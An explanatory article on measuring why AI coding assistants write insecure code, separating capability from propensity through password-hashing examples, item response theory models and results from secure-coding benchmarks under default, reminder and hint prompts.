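# Separating propensity from capability when evaluating coding assistants for insecure output

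## Insecure code and the explanations for it

A coding assistant is a language model that people use to write software, either on its own or inside an agent, a program that lets the model edit files and run commands. Assistants often write code that works but contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Researchers have counted such flaws since 2021, but counting them does not show what causes them. The model may be unable to write the secure version, or it may be able to but write the insecure one unless someone asks for security. Something else in the prompt may have affected the result, or the developer may never have said that security mattered. Finding out which explanation holds is useful because they call for different remedies.

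### How researchers judge generated code

The first popular coding assistants worked as autocomplete, proposing the next few lines as the programmer typed. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, distinguish these from chat models, which take requests in ordinary language, and from newer tools that can also run the code they produce. All of them learn mostly from public code written by people. The first version of The Stack, a dataset used to train several code models, held 6 terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages. Model developers then measure progress on benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that checks only whether the code works. Ji and colleagues warn that this gives developers a reason to put security second in training.

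A functional test runs a program to check that it does what the developer asked for. A security test runs it on attack input to check for a particular weakness. A static analyser looks for insecure patterns in code without running it, which takes little effort but misses some weaknesses and raises false alarms. The names of the weaknesses come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command.

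Functional and security tests should be used together. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *CWEval* that people often notice broken code easily, while vulnerabilities in working code are harder to see, especially for developers who know little about security. A security score alone, however, rewards useless code, because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities.

Two scores avoid this. The secure-and-working rate is the share of all tasks on which the code passes both the functional and the security tests. The insecure share of working code is the share of programs passing the functional tests that fail a security test. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran 32 models on the 119 tasks of the CWEval benchmark, with prompts that did not ask for secure code. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the functional tests on 94% of single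 attempts, but 28% of all its attempts passed those tests and failed on security. Its secure-and-working rate was therefore 66%, and the insecure share of its working code was about 30%. Among the newest flagship models in the study, the share of attempts that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini.

### A function that stores passwords

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a Python function that saves a new user's name and password, and another that checks a login. A website should store a hash of each password instead of the password itself, which anyone who copied the database could read. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length and is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. When the user logs in, the site hashes the password they enter and compares the result with the stored hash.

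One natural answer uses SHA-256, a standard general-purpose hash function, in a single line: `hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()`. This code passes the functional tests, which would register a user, log in with the right password, and try a wrong one.

MITRE's *CWE-916*, the catalogue entry for password hashes that take too little effort to compute, describes how an attacker who gets hold of the database can find passwords without reversing the hashes. They guess a password, hash the guess, compare it with the stolen hashes, and repeat, on their own machines, where no login page limits the number of tries. SHA-256 is fast by design, which helps the attacker. Encryption Consulting, a security company, says a single consumer graphics card can compute more than 10 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. At 10 billion a second, the card could try all 26⁸, or about 209 billion, passwords of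 eight lower-case letters in about 21 seconds.

The missing salt makes the attack easier. A salt is a random value that the program creates for each user, mixes into the password before hashing, and stores beside the hash. Without one, two users with the same password have the same hash, so the attacker can test each guess against every account at once and can prepare tables of hashes before the theft. A salt forces the attacker to start again for each user, but it doesn't slow the attack on any one user.

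To slow down guessing, the hash itself has to be slow. The bcrypt function, designed for passwords, takes a salt and repeats its internal work 2ᶜ times, where *c* is a cost setting that the developer chooses. A setting of 10 gives 1,024 repetitions, and each increase of 1 doubles the work. If a slow hash made every guess take 100,000 times as long, the 21 seconds would become 24 days for each user. In Python the secure answer is `bcrypt.hashpw(password.encode(), bcrypt.gensalt())`, which is hardly longer than the insecure one.

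Functional tests cannot distinguish the two answers. A security test could store the same password for two users and check that the hashes differ, then check how much work each hash took. The first check covers CWE-759, hashing without a salt, and the second covers CWE-916, hashing with too little computational effort. A single SHA-256 hash with a random salt would pass the first and fail the second. So in an evaluation, "secure" means free of the weaknesses that its tests cover.

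Some assistants in 2026 still make the error in the example above, while others have largely stopped making it. In the snippets that *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reviews, no model used the long-broken hash function MD5 and some used bcrypt, but many hashed passwords with plain SHA-256, using the same line as the example. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) reports better results. The models in that paper scored near the maximum on password hashing, using salted, purpose-built functions, while old human answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow scored the minimum.

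### Why an assistant might give the insecure answer

The model may be unable to write more secure code. It may never have learned that passwords need a slow hash, or it may get the bcrypt calls wrong, so that its secure attempts crash. This is a limit of capability, which is what the model can do under conditions that bring out its best performance. Asking the model to be careful will not fix the problem, but more or better training might, as might a stronger model or a library that hashes passwords correctly regardless of the surrounding code.

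A second possibility is that the model can write the bcrypt version but writes the SHA-256 version when the request doesn't mention security. This would be a problem of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it has more than one option. An instruction from the developer or the company that runs the assistant is the easier remedy, and training that changes the default behaviour is the more lasting one. Some early evidence suggests that ability was not always the obstacle. For *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024), researchers asked ChatGPT five times to store a password securely, and four of the five answers used bcrypt. Because the request included the word "securely", the result doesn't show what ChatGPT would have done without it.

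When an assistant completes a file, its prompt also includes the existing code, comments, imports and spelling mistakes, any of which could affect what it writes. If old MD5 code in the file leads the assistant to write more of the same, instructing it about password storage doesn't address the cause. The developer should instead repair the old code or place a secure function where the assistant will read it. An evaluator who suspects such an effect has to test the same task in several wordings and settings, because results may vary widely between prompts.

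Under the last explanation, it is unclear whether the assistant failed at all. The developer asked for a function that stores passwords and got one. Whether the assistant did anything wrong depends on what a developer may expect without asking. For passwords, there is a strong case for expecting a slow, salted hash. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, requires services to salt passwords and hash them with a scheme that has a cost factor, and advises setting that factor as high as practical. It is hard to imagine a developer of a real login page objecting. Expectations are less clear for other requirements, such as which file types and sizes an upload page should reject. To settle them, the developer can state the requirement, or the evaluator can name a published standard and apply it when the request doesn't state one.

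Ordinary human practice would be a poor standard because it would make even a plain SHA-256 password hash look respectable. According to *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), freelance developers in earlier research often used Base64, an encoding that anyone can undo, to protect passwords, and the developers in the paper's own study wrongly thought they were following best practice.

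More than one of these explanations can be true at once, as a study of computer science students shows. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) examined whether developers fail to store passwords securely because the task is too hard or because they do not think of security. They gave 20 students up to a day to build the registration page of a social network. They told half of them to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about Java frameworks. None of the ten students in the second group stored the passwords securely. Of the ten who were told to, four met the researchers' standard for a secure solution, and three of those four got the storage working.

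The instruction helped some students but not all. One who received it used a single unsalted SHA-256, the insecure answer above, and another used MD5. These two lacked up-to-date knowledge. In a pilot round, some students who had been told nothing about security went back and added secure storage after reading the questions in the closing survey. They already had the skill but had not thought the task called for it. The groups were too small to give reliable rates, and Naiakshina and colleagues did not set out to estimate any. The same design can be applied to assistants by keeping the task fixed, changing only the request, and seeing which ones improve.

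### The 2021 study of GitHub Copilot

The best-known early study of assistants mostly lacked that comparison. GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an autocomplete tool built on OpenAI's Codex models, in June 2021. Two months later, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) published *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, which they presented as the first systematic examination of the security of the code it generated. They wrote 89 scenarios, each a short unfinished program in which a naive completion could contain a particular weakness. Of these, 54 were in Python or C and covered 18 of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE lists as most dangerous. Another 17 were variants of one database task, and 18 were hardware designs in Verilog.

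For each scenario, they requested 25 suggestions and discarded duplicates and those with serious syntax errors. They used GitHub's static analyser CodeQL or manual inspection to check the rest only for the weakness the scenario targeted. About 40% of the 1,689 remaining programs were vulnerable. The rate was 44% in the main set, 37% in the database set and 28% in the hardware set.

Three of the scenarios are close to the running example. When the prompt was a registration page that should hash the user's password, 18 of Copilot's 20 suggestions were vulnerable. The count was 17 of 20 when the researchers supplied code that generated a salt, and 5 of 21 when they imported the bcrypt library at the top of the file. Copilot often proposed MD5 or a single round of SHA-256, and Pearce and colleagues counted both as insecure.

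Their explanation is that the model produces the most likely continuation of the text before it, given its training data, and the most likely code need not be the best code. Programmers once considered MD5 safe for hashing passwords, and later a single salted SHA-256. Old projects on GitHub still contain both, so Copilot kept suggesting them. This is plausible, but it does not show whether Copilot was unable to write secure code or tended not to. A model trained only on outdated code could not write anything better, but it could produce the same number of vulnerable programs as a model trained on both outdated and better code that merely favors the more common kind.

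Later researchers, including Ji and colleagues and Santos de Moura and colleagues, still cite the 40% figure. It describes a 2021 autocomplete tool on tasks that the researchers chose because they invite mistakes, so it does not estimate how often assistants write insecure code in everyday work. The design also could not separate the explanations for the insecure code. Pearce and colleagues did not test whether the programs worked. A program could count as non-vulnerable even if it updated a database record when the prompt asked for code to delete one, or if it broke off before the dangerous line. The other 60% therefore does not measure how often Copilot could write secure, working code. The 40% figure also combines scenarios that the paper describes as requests to do something "safely" with scenarios that did not mention security.

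The database variants came closest to a controlled experiment. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. With "in a secure manner" added to the comment, 10 of 25 were, but the samples are too small to distinguish this increase from chance. Nearby code had a much larger effect. When the file already contained a secure database function, none of 18 suggestions was vulnerable, and when it contained an insecure one, 17 of 18 were. This is good evidence that context shifted Copilot's output, though only for one task and one weakness.

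Other cases remain open to several explanations, as the bcrypt import shows. The import may have given the model a tool it would not have found on its own. It may have made the file resemble the work of careful programmers, whose code tends to continue carefully. Or it may have served as an implicit request to use bcrypt. The fall from 18 in 20 to 5 in 21 is consistent with all three explanations.

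## Capability and propensity as measurable quantities

An assistant's output varies between attempts, so exact definitions must start from a probability. Here, *p*(*t*, *c*) is the probability that the assistant's code for task *t*, requested under conditions *c*, passes both the functional and security tests. The conditions include the wording of the request, the surrounding files, the tools and the model's settings. The average of *p* over a benchmark's tasks is the secure-and-working rate under those conditions.

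Default behaviour is the value of *p* when the request doesn't mention security. Capability is the highest value *p* reaches under any conditions the evaluator allows, and elicitation is the search for allowed conditions that raise *p*. The evaluator has to exclude some conditions, since a prompt that contains the finished bcrypt function would only measure copying.

Propensity is the value of *p* under stated conditions, on tasks where the model has more than one option. Suppose a model cannot produce a working bcrypt call under any prompt. It will fail the password task every time, but it has no propensity to choose SHA-256 over bcrypt, because bcrypt was not an option.

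### Three hard cases

Suppose a model writes the secure version once in 50 tries. Whether it "can" write secure code depends on how high its success rate must be, and studies of reasoning in language models use different thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's reach if the chance of a correct answer exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%, so a 2% chance is enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a chance below about 2.3% as negligible, because a model with no successes in 128 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 3/128. One success in 50 is too little evidence to decide under either rule, because it is compatible with true rates from about 0.05% to 10.6%.

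How the developer uses the attempts matters more than the threshold. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.02 and *k* = 50, this is 64%. Such a model could be useful to a company that generates 50 versions and runs a good security test on each, but not to a developer who accepts the first suggestion.

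*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates these two situations with a ceiling, the share of tasks that a model solves on at least one attempt, and a floor, the share that it solves on every attempt. In the paper's invented example, a model that solves nine tasks out of ten on all four attempts has a ceiling and a floor of 90%. If it solves each of those nine on only some attempts, the ceiling stays at 90% and the floor drops to zero. A single success in 50 attempts raises only the ceiling. If all 50 were default requests, that success is weak evidence about capability, because the same model might succeed 45 times when asked to be careful.

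Suppose a model writes secure code only when the request names the weakness, for example by warning against password hashes that are too fast to compute. It can evidently write the code, but it hasn't shown that it can find the problem. *SEEK* (2026) illustrates the difference with a task whose prompt described only the desired functionality. The generated program worked as requested but allowed command injection, in which an attacker's input runs as an operating-system command. To avoid this, the model would have had to work out for itself which weaknesses might arise.

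*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, distinguishes two kinds of capability. A model's natural capability on a step is its success rate without help on the earlier steps. Its intrinsic capability is its success rate when the evaluator supplies the correct results of those steps. A model that needs a warning to write a secure password function has the intrinsic capability to do so but has not shown the natural capability. Both rates are worth knowing, and an evaluator who reports only the rate with hints and calls it capability credits the model with work done by whoever wrote the hints.

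In the last case, the model's secure version breaks the feature. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini to criticise and improve its own code on a task where the weakness was a predictable starting value for encryption. The model switched the cipher from CBC mode to GCM, which also detects tampering. This is often a sensible change, but the task's decryption step expected CBC, so the functional test failed. The attempt rightly counts as a failure under the definition above, because nobody can use the program, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. The model could have kept CBC and made the starting value random, and a request that stressed compatibility might have led it to do so.

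### A formula for ability and a formula for tendency

A secure-and-working rate of 40% mixes how good the model is with how hard the tasks are. Psychologists have the same difficulty with exam scores, and they deal with it through item response theory, a family of models that give the test-taker and each question separate numbers. In the two-parameter logistic model, the chance of success on a question is

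P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The chance of success never falls as ability increases, and the parameter *a*, called discrimination, sets how sharply it rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals *b*, the chance is 50%. With *a* = 1, it is 88% when ability is two units above the difficulty and 12% when ability is two units below.

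Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that propensities need a different curve, because too much of a tendency can do as much harm as too little. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the certain $10, so only someone with a moderate attitude to risk picks the best option. Each question therefore has a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ, and the range between them is its "ideal band". The chance of success is

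P(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the tendency. The factor containing *b*ₗ approaches zero when the model has too little of the tendency, and the factor containing *b*ᵤ approaches zero when it has too much.

*A* is a scaling constant. Without it, the curve would never quite reach 1 and would peak lower for narrow bands, even though a model in the middle of a band should do equally well whatever the band's width. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues correct for this using *r*, half the width of the band. They replace *a* with *a*′ = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1 and set *A* = 1/σ(*a*′*r*)². The chance of success is then exactly 1 in the middle of the band and close to 0.5 at its edges. They set the limits for the gamble at −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With *a* = 1, a model at −1 always picks the best option, a model at 1 picks it about 54% of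 the time, and a model at 3 picks it about 4% of the time.

The capability model is a special case of this one, in which the propensity band has no upper edge because no amount of the tendency is too much. As *b*ᵤ goes to infinity, the factor containing it and *A* both go to 1, and *a*′ returns to *a*. This leaves σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)), the two-parameter logistic model with difficulty *b*ₗ.

Using a band also distinguishes two cases in which a single target value would be zero. The band runs from minus infinity to infinity when the tendency makes no difference on a question, and shrinks to the point zero when exact neutrality is needed.

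### What the researchers measured

To measure propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues needed questions that a model would not fail for lack of ability. They used generative AI to produce 1,412 easy multiple-choice questions on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. GPT-4.1 assigned each question a band using a written scale from −3 to +3. The researchers then ran twelve models with no system prompt and with system prompts that pushed them towards each of the seven levels. For each model and prompt, they calculated the θ that made the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

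For most combinations of model and propensity, the level requested in the prompt correlated with the measured level at 0.9 or higher, although one Nemotron model hardly responded to the introversion prompts (0.12). The models also differed in their default levels. With no system prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale.

In a harder test, the researchers checked whether propensities help predict performance on other tasks. They took 360 questions with accompanying passages, half of them unanswerable from the passage, and trained classifiers to predict which ones a model would get right. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers that used 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands averaged 0.67 to 0.69. Adding the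 question's band for ultracrepidarianism raised the averages by just under 0.02.

The researchers repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, none designed around a propensity. Adding the bands raised AUROC by 0.019 when the classifier predicted results on a benchmark missing from its training data. When the training data included questions from the same benchmark, the gain was a negligible 0.0015. So propensities carry some information that abilities don't, but the gains are small and the classifiers are still far from accurate.

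In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues extended the approach to 28 propensities and 8,376 questions in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. GPT-4o wrote each question to fit an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then judged the band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both ends of the judged band were within one level of the intended ends for 83.2%. This shows that the two models apply the same written scales in roughly the same way. Romero and colleagues did not estimate any model's propensities.

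Neither paper tested secure coding. The battery's "Security" propensity is one of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic human values. The battery's closest example to secure coding is in the cooperativeness scale, where the choice is between using an authentication module from the team's shared code and writing a new one. That example concerns willingness to work with others, not the safety of either module.

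### Whether more security is always better

For security knowledge and skill, the capability model seems right. It is hard to think of a task where knowing more about password hashing would make the code worse. The tendency to add defences is different, because more is not always better. Suppose a bcrypt work factor of 10 makes each login take a twentieth of a second. A work factor of 4 would make stolen hashes 64 times faster to crack, while 20 would make every login take 51 seconds. Using bcrypt in the wrong place also does harm. A model that used it whenever a request contained the word "hash" would get passwords right but file checksums wrong, because the random salt would give identical files different hashes.

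Patir and colleagues found signs of such a trade-off. When they had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticise and revise its own code, the secure share of its working programs rose from 71% to 96%, but the share of programs that worked fell from 85% to 60%. The secure-and-working rate went from 61% to 57%, a change that could be due to chance. The insecure share of working code would have shown only the improvement, because it excludes programs that the revision broke. The secure-and-working rate falls when a model is either too cautious or not cautious enough.

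These breakages may partly reflect a lack of skill rather than an excess of caution. A good engineer can be very careful without breaking decryption, because being careful includes checking what the rest of the program expects. A more skilled model can probably add more defences before anything breaks, but the two-sided formula doesn't account for this, because it uses the same band for every model on a given question. Skill does not remove every drawback of caution, though. Even when well written, a very slow hash makes users wait, and a strict upload filter turns away some legitimate files.

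The tendency to add defences therefore seems to have an acceptable band, with an upper limit that is high for some tasks and low for others. An assistant can be very cautious when storing passwords on a new site, but it has much less room for caution when changing the encryption in a program that has to read old data. Evaluators would need both kinds of task to fit the two-sided model to secure coding. If assistants could fail only by being careless, the results wouldn't show where caution becomes excessive.

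### Noticing, knowing and implementing

To write secure code on its own, a model has to notice that the task carries a risk, know a defence, and implement it without breaking the feature. Patir and colleagues similarly point out that a model may get the same failing verdict because it never knew the defence, knew it but didn't recognise that it applied, applied only part of it, or broke the program by overdoing it.

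Suppose a model recognises the risk on 60% of tasks, can name the right defence for 90% of the risks it recognises, and implements 80% of those defences correctly. It then writes secure, working code on 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43%, of the tasks. With the other rates unchanged, naming the right defence every time would raise this only to 48%, while recognising every risk would raise it to 72%. This is a simplification, because code can be secure even when the model misses the risk, for instance when a web framework blocks an attack by default. Still, it shows how a model could do well on a security quiz and write insecure code more than half the time.

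Knowing a defence in general terms may not be enough to implement it. In one of Patir and colleagues' examples, a model's code checked a value before placing it in an HTTP header, as it should have. But it checked for valid UTF-8 text instead of rejecting line breaks, so an attacker could insert their own headers.

Noticing is harder to measure, because asking about a flaw helps the model find it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. When the result was vulnerable, they asked the agent to review it for bugs, and on average the agents identified the flaw they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. The agents could therefore often recognise their own flaws when asked to look for bugs, but the figure does not show how often they would have noticed them while writing the code.

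A model can fail to notice a weakness because of its propensity or its capability. If a generic reminder leads the model to find the weakness, it was able to notice but did not do so by default. If the model still misses the weakness after several different reminders, it may be unable to find the problem without help.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks and counts the programs that both work and are secure. The count is 40 by default, 55 with a generic reminder, and 75 with a hint that names the weakness.

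The reminder contains no information about any particular task, so the model must have found the weakness and the defence by itself on the tasks the reminder fixes. Its default failures on those tasks were therefore not failures of capability. They may not have been negligence either, since the gain of 15 tasks would be the same whether the model had ignored an obvious need or made a reasonable guess about what the developer wanted.

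The further gain of 20 tasks is harder to interpret, because an exact hint supplies information as well as motive. It names the weakness to look for, and it suggests more strongly than a general reminder does that someone cares about the result. The evaluator can try to separate the two by increasing the motive alone, for instance with a warning that an expert will attack the code. If that also brings the count to 75, the model didn't need the information. If the count stays near 55, the obstacle was probably noticing the weakness. A long list of possible weaknesses, only one of which applies, would be an intermediate test, since the model would still have to identify the relevant one. As *SEEK* points out, only a small part of what is known about vulnerabilities bears on any one request.

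On the 25 tasks that fail even with the hint, the model may not know the defence or may be unable to implement it, but the hint may also be badly worded, or a test may reject a valid solution. The best elicited rate, 75%, is therefore only a lower bound on capability, which is the highest rate under all permitted conditions. The evaluator has tried three of them, and another could raise the rate considerably. On the CWEval benchmark, Patir and colleagues measured a secure-and-working rate of 72% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini with a security prompt, and 92% when the model worked inside an agent with access to files and a command line. From the prompt result alone, they could have mistaken a fifth of the tasks for ones beyond the model's ability. Sampling error makes the bound slightly less reliable, because a measured 75% on 100 tasks has a margin of about 8 points either way, and the best of several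 noisy results tends to be too high.

The totals also don't show which tasks get worse. The reminder's net gain of 15 could mean that it fixed 15 tasks and broke none, or that it fixed 25 and broke 10. In Patir and colleagues' comparison, for example, a security prompt made 20 tasks start passing the security test and 6 stop passing. If the reminder fixed 25 tasks and broke 10, the model has solved 65 tasks without anyone naming the weakness, the original 40 and the 25 new ones. By default it fails 25 of those 65, or 38%, which is a better measure of its propensity than the net gain of 15 in 100. The 10 broken tasks need a different remedy, because a stronger reminder might break more.

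Some of these changes will be due to chance. If a model succeeds on a task half the time, its result will differ between two runs of the same request about half the time. The evaluator should therefore run the default request twice, count how many tasks change in each direction, and compare those counts with the changes that follow the reminder.

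## Security reminders and exact hints in the prompt

The three requests in the example of 100 tasks range from no mention of security to a generic reminder to an exact hint. Researchers have tested such requests on tasks ranging from programs of about ten lines to projects of several hundred thousand lines. Naming the weakness raised the score by 57 points in one study and by 3 in another.

### A calculator on a web server

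BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, was an early test of all three requests. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 web frameworks. In each task, the model writes the whole backend (the server-side code) of a small web application. Automated tests start the program, send it ordinary HTTP requests, and then attack it.

In one scenario, the model builds a web calculator that takes an expression such as `2+3*4` from a visitor and returns the answer. Python's built-in function `eval()` does this in one step, and a program that uses it can pass the functional tests. But `eval()` runs any Python expression, so an attacker can send `__import__('os').system('ls')` and the server will run an operating-system command. A secure calculator has to parse the expression itself and accept only numbers, brackets and arithmetic operators.

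A model may use `eval()` by default because it lacks knowledge of the danger or because it doesn't apply that knowledge. Switching to a proper parser after a generic security reminder shows that it already had the knowledge. If it switches only when the request names code injection, it could write the secure version but had not connected the task with the risk. A hint can also lead to a broken program. For example, Python's `ast.literal_eval()`, a common safe substitute for `eval()`, accepts only plain values such as numbers and lists, so a calculator that relied on it would block the attack but could not multiply.

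The programming language matters as well. Go has no built-in equivalent of `eval()`, the easy insecure option, so a model writing the calculator in Go needs a parser regardless of its propensity for insecure code. Its success is therefore weak evidence about that propensity.

BaxBench's original scores are now out of date. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against roughly half of each model's working programs. The effects of the prompts are of more lasting interest. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the generic reminder helped reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, but not the others. One plausible reason is that a reasoning model can turn "be secure" into a list of specific dangers before it writes any code, in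 effect writing its own hint. The reasoning models may also have been better at programming in general, and comparing different models cannot separate the two explanations.

Exact hints raised security further, but fewer of the programs worked. Results also varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In the Logger and Forum scenarios, a reminder removed nearly all the flaws. For at least those tasks, the models could recognise the risk and knew a defence, but left it out when the prompt didn't mention security.

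### Generic reminders on current models

Newer models respond more strongly to security reminders. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) ran four models as agents on 450 tasks, then repeated the run with an added sentence asking for code without any plausible vulnerabilities. The share of programs that were both secure and working rose by 15 to 21 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, or roughly 70 to 95 more tasks per model, which is far too many to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the exception. The share of programs that worked barely changed, perhaps because the added sentence also told the agents to satisfy the functional requirements.

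Propensity therefore accounted for much of the default failure rate in three of the four models, but most tasks stayed insecure even with the reminder. With it, the three models reached about 50% on weaknesses in file paths, memory safety and deserialisation (turning stored or transmitted data back into program objects). Their scores stayed low on information exposure and on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses.

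*Last Secure Code Benchmark* interprets these remaining failures as evidence that the models lack secure-coding knowledge. The ladder doesn't support that conclusion, because the researchers stopped at the generic reminder. A model may have learned that a server should refuse requests to internal addresses, yet fail to recognise that the feature it is writing could make one. The paper's explanation, that a reminder does not make an agent think about which data to withhold or which destinations to refuse, describes a failure to notice more than a lack of knowledge. An exact hint on the same tasks would have helped to distinguish the two.

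Other studies found weaker effects. The security prompt in *Broken by Default* (2026) cut the mean vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%. According to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Kharma and colleagues tested five models in four languages and found that prompting changed which weaknesses appeared but did not significantly reduce their number.

Reminders may even backfire, according to *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026). Flood works for IOActive, a security consultancy with a commercial interest in finding that AI-generated code needs expert review. He tested nine models with six levels of security prompting, from no mention of security to detailed principles, examples of secure and insecure code, and self-review. Adding only "write secure code" lowered the scores of seven models by 1.0 to 6.4 points, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's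 by 3.8 and Claude Opus 4.6's by 5.8. Code examples raised the scores of six of the nine models.

These numbers may be unreliable because Flood scored the code with static detectors and did not test whether it worked. His default ranking puts StarCoder2, a small open model for code, above GPT-5.4. This could be because the weaker model's programs were shorter or less complete, which would give the detectors less to flag. A reminder could prompt a model to write more code, which would give them more to flag. The report also gives inconsistent average scores of 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places.

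Random variation is also a problem. When Flood ran models five times at a setting that makes their output more random, the gap between a model's best and worst score averaged 6.65 points, larger than any of the declines. But chance probably doesn't explain everything. At all five levels of prompting, CodeLlama scored at least 4 points below its default, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 4 points above its own. The models probably responded differently, but it isn't clear that CodeLlama's code became easier to attack.

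### Hints inside large projects

Many developers now let an agent add features to an existing project and barely read the code, a practice known as vibe coding. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SusVibes to test the security of this practice. The benchmark has 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python projects. They started from commits (recorded changes) that fixed a known vulnerability. For each one, they went back to the version before the fix, had an agent delete the vulnerable feature, and had another agent write a request for it that did not mention security. They confirmed that the old code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and that the fixed code passed both.

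Every task is therefore one that a human developer once got wrong, so the failure rates do not estimate how often agents write insecure code in general. The tasks are also large. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solution changes 175 of them.

Zhao and colleagues tested more specific guidance with Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, in the agent program SWE-agent. In one condition, the agent received a list of the weaknesses covered by the benchmark and had to select the relevant ones before writing code. In another, it received an exact hint naming the weakness the task was prone to. The last column below is the secure-and-working rate divided by the working rate.

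| Request | Working | Secure and working | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent picks the risks | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Exact hint | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Although the feature requests do not mention security, Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities" in all three conditions, so the experiment has no baseline without a reminder. The 11.8% therefore does not measure default behaviour. The experiment shows what further guidance adds to a generic reminder, but not what the reminder itself achieves.

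The exact hint raised the number of tasks with secure, working code from 22 to 28, a small gain. If it fixed six tasks and broke none, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but if it fixed 11 and broke 5, an imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

Zhao and colleagues used a transition matrix to show how task outcomes changed when the agent picked the risks. Its rows are the outcomes with the generic reminder (broken, working but insecure, or secure and working). Its columns are the same three outcomes when the agent picked the risks, and each cell gives the share of tasks that went from one outcome to the other. Overall, the number of working but insecure programs fell from 84 to 66, while secure ones rose by 5 and broken ones by 13. The matrix shows that many insecure programs became secure, while some that had been secure and working broke.

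Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent became better at defending against risks but concentrated on them so much that it neglected functional requirements and edge cases. This would fit the idea of an upper limit on useful caution. But the agent also had to read a long catalogue, select from it and save the selection in a separate file. The exact hint required none of this extra work, and the number of working programs fell by only 3, compared with 13 here. The extra work may therefore have done more harm than the emphasis on security.

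### Noticing the right weakness is not enough

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the agent had picked the right risks. It selected an average of 7.2 weaknesses per task, though usually only one was correct. The selection included the correct weakness for 67% of the working solutions that were secure and 56% of those that were insecure. Zhao and colleagues read the difference as evidence that spotting the risk leads to better code. That is plausible, but with only 27 secure solutions, a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

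The 56% is more informative. In that share of these cases, the agent listed the weakness the task was prone to and then wrote code that had it. But the weakness was one of seven on the list, so the agent may not have recognized the danger in any useful sense, and it may not have known where in the code the weakness applied.

One task shows how large that gap can be. Django, a Python web framework, has a function called `verify_password()` that compares a typed password with the stored hash. Password hashing is deliberately slow, as in the bcrypt example. Some accounts have no usable password to compare against, for instance because the user signs in through another service. The secure version still runs a hash for these accounts and discards the result, but the agent's version returned immediately.

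That shortcut lets an attacker time login attempts to collect valid usernames for phishing or password guessing, although it looks like sensible programming and passed the functional tests. Django computes a hash even when someone enters a username that doesn't exist, so a very fast refusal means the account is real.

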